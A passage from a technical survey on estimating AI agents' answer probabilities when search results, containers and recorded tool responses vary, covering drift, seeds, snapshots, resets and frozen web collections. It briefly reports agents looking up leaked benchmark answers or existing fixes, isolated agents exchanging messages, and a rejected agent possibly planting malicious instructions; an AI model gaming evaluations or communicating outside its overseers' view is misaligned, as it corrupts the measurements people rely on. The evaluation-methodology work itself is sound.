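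An evaluator who wants to separate the system's own randomness from drift should repeat queries quickly. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the search tool Reddit Answers, sent the same 10,000 queries three times, about five hours apart, because a gap of days or weeks would have mixed the two. *QRAE* (2026), which tests a way of shortening what search agents read, reports five full runs per benchmark and acknowledges that the live search results varied along with the model's random choices. The spread between its runs therefore combines both.

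### What repeated runs assume

Averaging repeated runs reliably estimates the answer probability if the runs are independent, have the same distribution, and all start with the environment in the same state. Live search can violate each of these conditions.

In the search example, the answer probability of "yes" was 0.652 under the engine's original ranking and 0.372 under the new one. If the ranking changes halfway through 100 runs, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.512, which doesn't match the answer probability under either ranking. That figure describes the test period, but it applies to next week only if next week has the same mix of rankings.

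Independence fails when runs share a hidden state. The engine with two indexes, described earlier, returns only page A on 70% of days and only page B on the rest. If an evaluator does all 100 runs on one day, about 82% of the answers will be "yes" on a page-A day and about 26% on a page-B day. The average over many days is still 0.652, but a single day's figure is unlikely to be close to it. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.04, but the true standard error is about 0.26 because all 100 runs depend on a single choice of index. Together they estimate the long-run average about as precisely as three or four independent runs would. If the engine chooses its index independently each day, one run on each of 100 days would reduce the standard error to 0.048.

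The evaluator's own runs may also change the environment. For example, the search service might allow 40 queries a day and then return an error. The agent searches in 80% of its runs, so it would use up the quota after about 50 runs. If it answers "yes" half the time after an error, as it does without a search, the probability of "yes" is 0.5 in the remaining runs and averages about 0.576 over 100 runs. The evaluator can restore the quota by waiting until the next day, but can't return the whole web to its earlier state.

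### Leaked answers and traces of earlier runs

Records of earlier evaluations can become search results. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a search agent that suspected its puzzle came from a public dataset. It opened a page of evaluation logs and found an earlier solver's answer, marked as correct. The earlier run had changed what a later one could read, though through a published log and not necessarily through anything the earlier solver did on the web.

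Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 corrects the model's BrowseComp scores for similar reasons. In a test that used several agents together, an improved check found 11 questions with unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still answered 8 of them correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a difference of three questions out of 1,266. The leaks therefore had little effect on the overall score, but these figures don't show whether earlier runs had caused any of them.

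Leaks are more common in older tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six sets of medical questions, mainly with an agent called Tongyi Deep Research. For nearly a quarter of the questions in one set, MedMCQA, the agent found pages containing both the question and its answer. The researchers estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. Their method assumes that questions with and without leaks are equally difficult, which may be wrong if easier questions circulate more widely.

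Runs can also affect each other directly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents in one evaluation had exchanged messages.

### Chance, frequency or credence

Even an evaluator who knows everything about the search engine has to decide what the 0.7 in the example means. Philosophers disagree about what a probability is, and the disagreement matters most for events that happen only once, such as a search on a particular afternoon.

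One view is that the response has a *chance*, a tendency of the engine itself that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. This fits an engine that randomises on purpose, for example by applying a new ranking to 30% of requests. But much of what an engine does is ordinary computation, so its exact index, settings and workload may give one page a chance of 1. The answer probability is then 0.82 if that page is A or 0.26 if it is B, not 0.652.

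The same argument casts doubt on the language model's probabilities. Software usually draws tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic program that starts from a number called a seed. Given the seed and the exact arithmetic, the model's next reply is certain too. To treat the model's 0.9 as a chance, we have to ignore the seed and consider only less detailed facts, and we could then treat the search engine the same way. But the designers of a sampling program specify what varies and with what distribution, while nobody has specified which features of a live search engine should vary or how often each combination should occur.

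On the frequency view, 0.7 is the share of searches that return page A in a long series. A single response doesn't have a frequency, so we have to choose a series to place it in. For the engine with two indexes, page A's frequency is 0.7 over many days but 0 or 1 within any one day. The answer probability is therefore 0.652 for the series of all days, and either 0.26 or 0.82 for today. Philosophers call the choice of series the *reference class problem*, and more data doesn't solve it.

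A long-run frequency may not exist. Suppose a search engine returns page A for one day, page B for the next two, page A for the next four, and so on, with each period twice as long as the last. The share of days with page A then keeps moving between one third and about two thirds. With the same number of runs each day, the share of "yes" answers keeps moving between about 0.45 and 0.63. An evaluator can calculate the average at any time, but it doesn't approach a limit.

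The remaining option is *credence*, a person's degree of belief. Someone who is 70% confident that the search will return page A, and who accepts the model's probabilities, should be 65.2% confident that the agent will answer "yes". An evaluator can assign a credence even to the result of a single search on a changing web, but the number depends on the evaluator's beliefs as well as on the agent. Someone who accepts the same model probabilities but is only 20% confident of page A should be 37.2% confident of "yes". Evaluators can update their credences on evidence, including evidence of drift. For example, an evaluator who expects the search engine to change will give less weight to last year's runs than to yesterday's. A published credence is hard to interpret unless its author also states the beliefs about the engine behind it.

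### Bounds that hold for every engine

If nobody trusts any distribution over responses, the evaluator can still use the bounds from the first section. When A and B are the only possible pages, the bounds are 0.26, for an engine that always returns page B, and 0.82, for one that always returns page A.

Fixed responses also produce the extremes when an agent makes many tool calls. Imagine a rulebook that lists one response for every history that could end in a tool call. A random environment behaves as if it picked a rulebook at random before the run and then followed it. The answer probability is therefore an average over rulebooks. In the example, this is

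0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.652

In a random environment, the answer probability is an average of its values under the possible rulebooks, so it can't be higher than the largest of those values or lower than the smallest. This is also true when the environment has a hidden state, because a hidden state only affects how likely each rulebook is.

For a finite number of possible responses and a limited number of turns, one can find the best rulebook by working backwards from the end of the run. If h is a history that ends in a tool call, the highest achievable probability of "yes" from that point is

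U(h) = max over o of [ sum over a of π(a | h, o) × U(h, o, a) ]

where o is the next observation, a is the model's next action, and U is 1 for a run that has ended in "yes" and 0 for one that has ended in any other answer. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lower bound. In the search example, the maximum after a search is 0.9, from page A. Including the runs without a search gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

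A real agent has too many possible actions and observations for this calculation. A tester can instead choose some pages, serve each one in repeated runs and average the results for each page. Apart from sampling error, the highest and lowest averages lie inside the true bounds. This test can show that an agent is dangerous but can't prove that it is safe, because an untested page may be worse. On the open web, where anybody can publish a page, the true bounds for an agent that always searches may be close to 0 and 1.

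Even if the engine changes between runs or is affected by earlier ones, the next run answers "yes" with probability between 0.26 and 0.82, as long as the model stays the same, starts without memory and makes fresh random choices. Error messages count as responses, so the bounds have to allow for them if they can occur. If none can occur, the share of "yes" answers in 1,000 successive runs has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 0.87, even for the engine whose frequencies never settle. This follows from a version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows each run to depend on earlier ones.

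*Imprecise probability* develops this idea by representing uncertainty with a set of distributions instead of one. The lowest and highest probabilities in the set are called the lower and upper probability, here 0.26 and 0.82 for "yes". Oh and colleagues, citing Walley (1991), name imprecise probability as one possible tool for agents that face unreliable or adversarial observations in a randomly changing environment, but they don't work out how to apply it.

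Evidence can shrink the set. If the evaluator assumes that the engine returns page A between 50% and 80% of the time, the answer probability lies between 0.54 and 0.708. The narrower range depends on that assumption, which past searches support only if the engine doesn't change too much. An operator who requires a probability of "yes" above 0.6 still can't tell from this range whether the agent qualifies, and has to learn more about the engine or decide according to the worst case.

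Two models can be compared even when their ranges overlap. The second model from the first section, which answers "yes" with probability 0.6 after page B, has a range of 0.58 to 0.82, which overlaps with the first model's range. But if both models face the same engine, the second model's probability of answering "yes" is higher by 0.32 times the probability of page B, so it is never less likely to answer "yes" than the first. To check this on the live web, an evaluator should alternate runs of the two models, so that any change in the engine affects both about equally.

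## Code execution in sandboxes: fixed seeds, snapshots and rewinding

An evaluator can stop a computer that only the agent uses from changing, or return it to an earlier state, neither of which is possible with the live web. Tests of coding agents usually use such a computer. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve a reported issue in a software project, and automated tests check the result. Each run starts in a *container*, an isolated set of files and programs that shares the core of the host machine's operating system. The agent's actions are mostly commands, and its observations are their output.

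### What still varies inside a container

A container fixes the files at the start of a run, but the same command can still give different output. *Reproducible Containers* (Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happens when turning source code into installable programs. The researchers built each of 15,761 packages twice inside Docker, a widely used container system, and changed conditions such as the time and the number of processors between the two builds. No package came out the same both times, because a standard archiving tool writes the time into its output. After the researchers removed these timestamps, only 24% of the packages matched bit for bit.

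Their own system, DetTrace, intercepts the requests that programs make to the operating system and replaces any answer that could vary.

| What varies | What DetTrace does |
|---|---|
| Clock | Reports a count of how often the program has asked for the time |
| Random numbers | Supplies them from a generator with a chosen seed |
| Order of threads (parts of a program that run at once) | Runs the threads of each process one at a time |
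| Order of files in a directory | Sorts them by name |
| Type of processor | Always reports the same simple, single-core processor |
| Timers | Makes them expire immediately |
| Network | Refuses the connection and reports an error |
| Disk space | Can't fix it, so a run may crash |

All 12,130 packages that DetTrace could build were identical across two builds. A random sample of 1,000 also matched across two machines with different processors and Linux versions, after the researchers also fixed the reported size of a directory. The builds took 3.49 times as long overall, though a scientific program that made few system calls slowed by less than 2%.

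The remaining 3,631 packages took too long or used something DetTrace doesn't support. The network restriction is awkward for coding agents because it also stops programs in the same container from connecting to each other. An agent needs such connections when it starts a web server to test its work, for example. DetTrace also can't intercept one family of processor instructions, so a program that uses them deliberately can still behave unpredictably. Meta (2022) released a successor called Hermit, which also intercepts requests to the operating system.

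Blocking the internet removes a source of variation, but it can also change the task. Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, restricted internet access on the SWE-bench Pro test and hid each project's edit history. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. An automated audit had found that Opus retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful runs. Cursor made both changes at once, so the figures don't show how much of the drop came from the internet restriction.

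### Memory and time limits

A container's memory and time limits also affect how reliably a test runs and what it measures. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The strictest setting killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the most generous had no limit.

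Infrastructure errors, such as a killed container, fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest resource limit to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources. The success rate didn't change by more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Even if all the avoided errors had become successes, about 2 points of that gain would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the gain to approaches that only work with plenty of memory, such as installing large packages.

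Scores differed by 6 points between the strictest and most generous settings. On SWE-bench, Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points, since those tasks need less memory.

The memory limit is therefore part of the environment, and the agent has a different probability of success under each limit. Repeating the test under a strict limit makes the estimate for that limit more precise, but doesn't bring the estimate closer to the probability under a generous limit. Anthropic recommends that a test specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher level at which the software kills the container, so that brief spikes in memory use don't end runs at random.

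A time limit in seconds makes the result depend on the speed of the machine and of the service that runs the model. Anthropic's staff noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, possibly because of traffic on that service, but they haven't measured the effect. Limiting the number of tool calls instead avoids this dependence. Running an agent in DetTrace with the same time limit could increase it, because programs would run more slowly.

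Some tasks may not run at all. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure difficulties. A score on those 477 problems averages over a different set of tasks than a score on all 500.

### How much of the noise comes from the model?

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran all of SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of twelve configurations, 60,000 runs in total. They paired each of three models with two scaffolds, the software that passes commands and results between a model and its container, and ran each pair at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

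| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature: mean score ± standard deviation, % | Temperature 0: mean score ± standard deviation, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
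| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Temperature 0 removes the deliberate random choice of tokens, yet the standard deviation rose in four of the six pairs and didn't fall in any. Each standard deviation comes from only ten scores, though, and could easily be off by a quarter. The randomness that remains at temperature 0 comes from numerical noise in the model, described in the section on training, and any variation in the containers.

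A tiny difference can change one token, which changes the next command, and by the end the two runs may have little in common. The spread of the final scores is therefore a poor measure of the original disturbance, and we can't conclude from it that these two sources of variation are as large as the random choice of tokens.

Two runs can diverge before the container could have any effect. In one example, Qwen3-32B attempted the same task twice at temperature 0, and both runs began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", before the model had used a tool in either run. This led to different commands, and the first run failed while the second succeeded. Half of the Qwen3-32B pairs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared in the nano-agent scaffold had diverged by token 32, probably also before any command had returned a result.

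The containers may add further variation later in a run, but the study didn't measure this separately. One way to measure it would be to rerun the commands from a recorded run in several fresh containers and compare the output. The model would play no part, so any difference would come from the environment.

The published figures limit how much a shared disturbance, such as an overloaded server, can have contributed to the variation in scores between runs. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times, so 37.4% of tasks had mixed results. If the tasks vary independently, whole-test scores should have a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points, and the observed figure was 1.5. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the same calculation gives 1.1 to 1.2, and the observed figure was 1.1. A disturbance that affected many tasks in the same run would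 have made the observed spread noticeably wider.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs about 9 runs per agent to reliably detect a 2-point difference and about 36 to detect a 1-point difference. These figures apply only if both agents run in the same environment. If one agent had more memory, extra runs could confirm that the scores differ, but the memory may have caused the difference.

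### When every observation is certain

Suppose an evaluator fixes everything in the table above, along with the starting files and the limits. Each command then has only one possible result, given the history. The environment factor is 1 for a run whose observations match what the container would return, and 0 for any other run. For every run that can occur,

trajectory probability = policy factor

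Anyone with evaluation access to the model can now compute the probability of a recorded run exactly, without estimating anything about the environment.

The policy factors are now also enough to compare different runs. The fallback phase that Cui and colleagues added to consensus sampling requires such comparisons.

Even in a deterministic container, the probability of an answer is a sum over every sequence of actions that leads to it. Suppose an agent runs ten unreliable tests, each of which may pass or fail. A given sequence of actions can produce 1,024 different sequences of results, and the container reduces these to one. It doesn't reduce the number of texts the model could write between tests, which is too large to sum over.

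Adding up the probabilities of distinct recorded runs that end in an answer gives a guaranteed lower bound on that answer's probability. If the search engine in the example always returns page A, the single run "search, A, yes" is enough to show that the answer probability of "yes" is at least 0.72. For a real coding agent the bound is almost useless, because a run of thousands of tokens usually has a tiny probability. The evaluator still has to estimate the answer probability from repeated runs, but the error now comes only from the model's randomness.

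### Random numbers as an input

Fixing a single seed can give a different probability from the one we want. If the seed determines which page the search engine returns, the probability of "yes" is 0.82 for some seeds and 0.26 for others, but no single seed gives the average over seeds, 0.652. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) shows how to make an environment deterministic without losing its randomness, by moving all the random draws to the start.

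An ordinary simulator takes the current state s and an action a, and draws the next state at random. Ng and Jordan write it instead as a deterministic function

next state = g(s, a, p)

where p is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The search engine, for instance, returns page A if p is at most 0.7 and page B otherwise. At the start of a run, the method draws a whole list of such numbers and treats the list as part of the hidden initial state. Each step uses up the next number. Once the list is fixed, nothing else in the environment is random, and someone who can't see the list observes exactly the same distribution as before. Ng and Jordan point out that such a function exists for any random environment, and that most simulators already contain one, because they call a random number generator.

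Each list selects one of the rulebooks described in the previous section, so the original answer probability is an average over lists. In a sandbox, the evaluator draws the lists, so their distribution is known, whereas nobody knows how likely each rulebook is with the live web.

Ng and Jordan call each fixed starting point a *scenario* and reuse the same scenarios for every policy. Suppose an evaluator draws ten scenarios for the search example, and six of them return page A. The first model's estimated probability of "yes" is 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.26 = 0.596. The second model's is 0.724, because it answers "yes" more often after page B. Both estimates are too low because the true probability of page A is 0.7, but the second model's estimate can't fall below the first's by chance, since both models get the same pages. If each model had its own scenarios, the evaluator would need about 3.6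 times as many for each model to estimate the difference between the two probabilities as precisely.

For problems with two possible actions, Ng and Jordan prove that the number of scenarios needed to evaluate a whole class of policies accurately depends on how complicated the policies are, but not on how large or complicated the environment is. Language models can represent a vast set of policies, so the theorem offers little assurance that a model trained on a handful of seeds won't learn the quirks of those seeds.

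DetTrace does for a container what this method does for a simulator, since the user can choose the seed. Keeping the random numbers aligned between agents is difficult in practice. If all the programs in a container draw from one sequence, an agent that runs an extra program shifts the numbers that every later program receives. Each run still has the right distribution, but the same program can then receive different random numbers under two agents with the same seed.

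The method requires control over the random draws. Ng and Jordan note that being able to return a physical simulation to any state doesn't readily provide that control. One can try again from the same point, but can't choose what happens next. Many sandboxes offer this weaker ability to return to an earlier state.

### Saving and branching a run

To return a coding agent to an earlier point, the operator has to restore the conversation, the files and the running programs. Deleting the later text restores the conversation, but it doesn't bring back a file the agent deleted or remove a package it installed. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that files and programs also have to be restored together. If the operator restores only the files, a program that is still running may have contents in memory that are no longer on the disk.

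The simplest way to save this state is to copy all of it, which is slow. Dong and colleagues found that on coding tasks an average step changed only 12.2% of the memory in use and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes. It keeps files in layers. To save them, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one for later edits. To go back, it switches to the old set of layers. To save a running program, it makes a frozen copy that shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. To restore the program, it duplicates the frozen copy.

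| System | Time to save, ms | Time to restore, ms |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072.0 | 424.7 |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 | 643.9 |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 | 1.86 |

Dong and colleagues measured all three systems on searches for solutions to SWE-bench tasks. Copying the files back and repeating all the agent's earlier commands took 14.2 seconds. DeltaBox also saves the state while the agent waits for the model to write the next action, so the agent loses no time. It can start 64 branches from one saved state in at most 5.1 milliseconds each. The developers made these measurements themselves, but the gap to the other systems is large.

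Other systems save different parts of the state. An E2B snapshot includes files, memory and running programs, and according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), several sandboxes can start from the same snapshot. *TenonAgent* (2026) saves only designated directories between actions and keeps the conversation outside the sandbox. If a program has to keep running from one action to the next, the system leaves the sandbox running instead. *Agent libOS* (2026) also saves the messages and any actions the model has generated but the software hasn't yet carried out. It discards those pending actions when it starts a new branch, so two branches don't both carry them out.

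The branches also have to be fair samples if they are used to estimate a probability. A memory snapshot includes the state of any random number generator in a running program, so two branches from that snapshot will draw the same "random" numbers unless the operator gives them new seeds. Branches on one machine may also compete for memory, so running 64 at once makes each more likely to hit a limit.

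How an operator chooses among branches also affects the estimated probability of an answer. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes a Linux function that lets several branches run in parallel and keeps the changes of the first one to finish successfully. This saves time but favours fast runs, so the share of kept branches that end in a given answer depends on the selection rule as well as the agent.

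Consensus sampling can reject a run only after the agent has acted, so a rejected agent could leave malicious instructions in a file for the next one. The operator can prevent this by saving the container before the first candidate runs and restoring it after each rejection. Every round then starts from the same state, and the risk bound is again R times the safe models' risk in the original environment, as long as the agents can't affect anything outside the container.

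### What resets add in theory

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each run starts at the beginning, and a long history may never occur twice, so the learner observes only one response to the last action in that history. If the environment can be reset to a saved state, the learner can return to the same point and repeat the action many times. For example, an evaluator can save a container just before an unreliable test, then restore it and run the test 100 times to estimate the probability that the test passes given exactly that history.

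*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) studies what a learner gains if it can return to any state it has already visited. The paper's main algorithm uses resets to check predictions of future reward. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, each with probability one half. The correct prediction is 0.5, but its squared error is 0.25 whichever state comes up. From single visits, the learner can't easily tell whether this error comes from a bad prediction or from chance. If it resets and repeats the action many times, the average value of the next state approaches 0.5, which shows that the prediction is right.

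Earlier algorithms without resets avoided this problem by making strong assumptions about the functions the learner uses to predict rewards. Mhammedi and colleagues assume only that one of the learner's candidate functions is correct for the best policy. They also assume that the environment has low "coverability", which roughly means that a single distribution over states and actions can cover everything that different policies would encounter. Under these assumptions, the number of runs the learner needs doesn't grow with the number of possible states, so it can handle observations full of complicated but irrelevant noise.

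The comparison is with the best guarantees known at the time, so it doesn't prove that learning without resets is impossible. The algorithm takes too much computation to be practical. A second algorithm is efficient but requires stronger assumptions. Both algorithms need resets only during training.

Practical systems had already benefited from resets. Mhammedi and colleagues cite Go-Explore, a program that returned to promising earlier positions in the video game Montezuma's Revenge and far outperformed the best agents trained without resets.

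### Estimating a rare event in stages

Resets also help with rare outcomes. Suppose a coding agent has a probability of 0.0001 of wiping a database inside its sandbox, and an evaluator wants to estimate this to within 10%. If p is the probability and n the number of complete runs, the relative standard error of the observed share is

√( (1 − p) / (n × p) )

Setting this to 0.1 gives n = 999,900, or about a million runs.

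Now suppose the agent can wipe the database only by passing four milestones in order. It has to find a file of passwords, open it, log in to the database and give the command to delete everything. Suppose also that a run which has reached one milestone always has a probability of 0.1 of reaching the next. The evaluator can then estimate each probability separately:

1. Start 3,600 runs from the beginning and save the state of each one that finds the file. About 360 will do so.
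2. Pick one of these saved states at random, restore it and let the agent continue. Do this 3,600 times, and save the state of each run that opens the file.
3. Repeat the procedure for the login and the deletion.
4. Multiply the four observed shares.

The squared relative error of each share is 0.9 / (0.1 × n) = 9/n, where n is the number of runs in that stage. When the errors are small and independent, the squared relative errors of the four shares add up to that of their product, which is 36/n. For a relative error of 10%, 36/n must equal 0.01, so n = 3,600. The four stages take 14,400 partial runs in total, about one seventieth of the number of complete runs needed without resets.

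An evaluator who works in stages doesn't need any probabilities from the model or the environment. Importance sampling (see the section on repeated runs) requires the true probability of the forced event and the ability to force it. Stages also work when the environment makes the event rare, provided that the event builds up gradually. If a single command triggers a disaster once in 10,000 attempts, the evaluator has no intermediate point to save.

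Real agents will rarely match the idealised case, in which every saved state has the same chance of success. Suppose that a tenth of the agents that find the file have already decided in their reasoning to open it, and the rest never will. A total of 3,600 runs from the 360 saved states then provides only 360 independent results, because every run from a given state ends the same way. The relative error for this stage alone rises from 5% to about 16%. The evaluator could reduce this error by saving more states in the previous stage.

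The milestones also have to cover every route to the harm. If the agent can wipe the database without the password, for example by deleting the database files, the product of the four shares leaves out those runs and the estimate is too low. Someone has to identify the harm and its likely routes beforehand, whereas complete runs can reveal accidents nobody expected.

### What rewinding leaves behind

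Restoring a container doesn't recall an email, return a payment or change anything on another company's server. Dong and colleagues distinguish between remote requests that DeltaBox can safely repeat after a restore, such as downloading a package, and those that change something elsewhere, such as writing to a remote database. Handling the second kind requires support from the remote service, such as a way to cancel a transaction. Another option is to delay the request until the operator decides to keep the run.

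Rewinding can make such an action more harmful. Suppose an agent pays a bill and the operator then restores an earlier state. The payment is no longer in the agent's conversation, so the agent may pay again. *Agent libOS* addresses part of this problem by keeping its log of external effects when it restores everything else.

*ACRFence* (2026) describes a system that checks tool calls after a restore. It logs every irreversible call, and when the agent makes a new one, a language model compares it with the logged call. If they differ only in incidental details, such as the time or a request number, the system returns the logged response instead of repeating the call. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, the system blocks the call, shows the agent the log and requires it to start an explicitly separate branch.

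Returning the first call's result to every branch that repeats the call can prevent a double payment, but it makes the branches less useful for estimation. If a payment service accepts 90% of payments and the first one went through, every such branch will record an accepted payment. A thousand of these branches contain only one observation of the service, so an evaluator who counted them separately would wrongly conclude that it never refuses a payment.

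## Recorded tool responses and frozen web collections

An operator can restore a container to an earlier state. They can't do this with somebody else's server, but they can save its responses and replay them in later runs. This *recorded environment* makes a test cheap and repeatable and lets an evaluator compare a new agent with one from a year ago, but it also changes which probability the test measures.

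Recordings come in two main designs. One stores each response under the call that produced it. The other stores a collection of documents, and a search program answers every query from that collection.

### Responses stored under their calls

ToolBench tests whether agents can solve tasks with thousands of public APIs, which are online services (such as a weather service) that other programs can call. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) retested four of ToolBench's published results months after the benchmark's release. The figures are shares of tasks that an automatic judge passed. An agent that backtracks can abandon one approach and try another.

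| Agent | Published, % | Repeated, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.5 | 35.2 |
| GPT-3.5, backtracking | 54.5 | 53.2 |
| ToolLLaMA | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| ToolLLaMA, backtracking | 57.0 | 34.0 |

ToolLLaMA with backtracking fell from first place to third. Some of the movement is noise, since three repetitions of GPT-3.5 with backtracking gave 46.5%, 50.5% and 55.0%, but that variation is too small to explain a fall of 23 points.

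Guo and colleagues called 16,464 of ToolBench's APIs and found that 55.6% failed. This figure overstates how many had stopped working, because 4,247 of the failures came from errors in the benchmark's own processing of the APIs' documentation. The other failures amount to about 30% of the APIs. In most of these cases, the service was unreachable, had disappeared, had changed its parameters or refused access.

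StableToolBench puts a server between the agent and the APIs. For each call, the server does the following:

1. It looks for a stored call to the same API with the same arguments. If it finds one, it returns the stored response.
2. If not, it calls the real API and returns the response if the call succeeds.
3. If the real API is unavailable, a language model writes a response based on the API's documentation. (The next section covers generated responses.)

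The server then saves the response from step 2 or 3, so the next identical call stops at step 1. By February 2024 the store held 164,980 responses.

To test the server, Guo and colleagues switched off half of the working tools. GPT-4 with backtracking solved 69.9% of tasks, compared with 69.7% when all the tools were on. Without the server, the same outage lowered agents' scores considerably. The server kept scores steady in this test, but those scores could still be inaccurate.

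### A collection that answers every query

BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed set of documents. To build it, Chen and colleagues first gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that support every clue in the question. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking these pages, marking the supporting passages and searching for missing evidence. Finally, to add distracting pages, the researchers split each question into about seven simpler queries, sent these to Google and saved up to 100 results for each.

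The collection has 100,195 documents. On average, a question has about 6 documents with evidence and 76 distracting ones. When the agent sends a query, a search program called a retriever returns the first 512 tokens of each of the five documents it ranks highest. If the retriever is deterministic, every query has exactly one response, as in the fully controlled container of the previous section, so the environment factor is 1 for any run that can occur.

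Because the documents stay the same, an evaluator can change the retriever and the agent separately. Chen and colleagues compared two retrievers: BM25, a traditional method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that compares meanings.

| Agent's model | Correct with BM25, % | Correct with Qwen3 retriever, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
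| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 |

A better retriever more than doubled the scores of Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. An evaluator testing on the live web might have credited such a gain to the model.

The researchers also gave two models all the evidence for each question, with no searching. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%, a gap of about 10 points. The gap was 25 points when the models had to search with the better retriever, so most of Qwen3-32B's disadvantage came from searching. Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average, while GPT-5 made more than 20.

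The environment in BrowseComp-Plus depends on the agent's search and reading tools as well as the documents. GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents instead of seeing only the first 512 tokens. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes agents that search the same collection with terminal commands instead of a retriever. Anyone reporting an answer probability for BrowseComp-Plus therefore has to specify the retriever, the number of results and the reading tool.

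### Frozen pages behind a live search

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research and forecasting, built a system halfway between a live search and a fixed collection. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Bench*, tested agents on 89 research tasks, such as finding the original source of a claim. For each task they had saved thousands of web pages, in one case 189,000. Their system, RetroSearch, handles a query like this:

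1. It sends the query to a live Google search.
2. It looks up each result in the saved pages and in public archives.
3. It removes results for which it has no saved copy.
4. A small language model writes a new preview of each remaining page from the saved text.
5. The agent receives the list in Google's usual format.

RetroSearch therefore freezes the pages but not their ranking. If Google changes its ranking, the agent sees the saved pages in a different order. If Google stops listing a page, it disappears from the agent's search results even though the saved copy still exists. Bosse and colleagues assumed that the live ordering has little effect but had not tested this. FutureSearch still described the same procedure on its results page in 2026, when the test had grown to 169 tasks.

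Bosse and colleagues ran agents based on eleven models on the live web and with RetroSearch, within two months. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents averaged 0.385 on the live web and 0.354 with the frozen pages, and nine of the eleven scored lower with the frozen pages. The agent based on o3 fell from 0.51 to 0.46. The researchers suggest that some relevant pages were missing from the store and that some of the differences were random.

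### Which probability a recording gives

Let c be a recording with one response for every call the agent can make. Once c is fixed, only the model's choices are random, so

P(y | c) = sum of the policy factors of all runs that end in y and match c

In the search example, the probability of "yes" is 0.82 with a recording that holds page A, 0.26 with one that holds page B, and 0.652 with the live engine. A thousand runs with the page A recording would produce an estimate close to 0.82, with a standard error of 0.012, and more runs would only bring it closer to 0.82.

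To recover the live probability, the evaluator has to average over recordings:

P(y) = sum over c of w(c) × P(y | c)

The weight w(c) is the probability that the live environment would have produced recording c. In the search example, where the agent searches at most once, the weighted average equals the average over rulebooks from the section on live search, 0.652. An evaluator doesn't need to know the weights in advance if the recordings are a fair sample. They could record the search independently on many days and average the results, so that page A counts in proportion to how often it came up. But the number of recordings limits the precision. With ten recordings, the standard error is about 0.08 however many runs the evaluator does on each, and reducing it to 0.03 takes about 73 recordings.

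The choice of which recordings to keep can distort the weights. An evaluator who keeps only one recording of each page will get 0.54. If the recordings come only from runs in which the first model searched and answered "yes", page A makes up 91% of them and the average is 0.77. Dropping failed calls also changes the weights. Suppose a fifth of live searches return an error, after which the agent answers "yes" half the time. The live probability is then 0.622, while recordings without errors still give 0.652. StableToolBench filters out most error messages but keeps some for realism.

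BrowseComp-Plus similarly keeps a question only if people could verify the evidence. An agent's score is conditional on the evidence being in the collection, and the live web may not contain that evidence.

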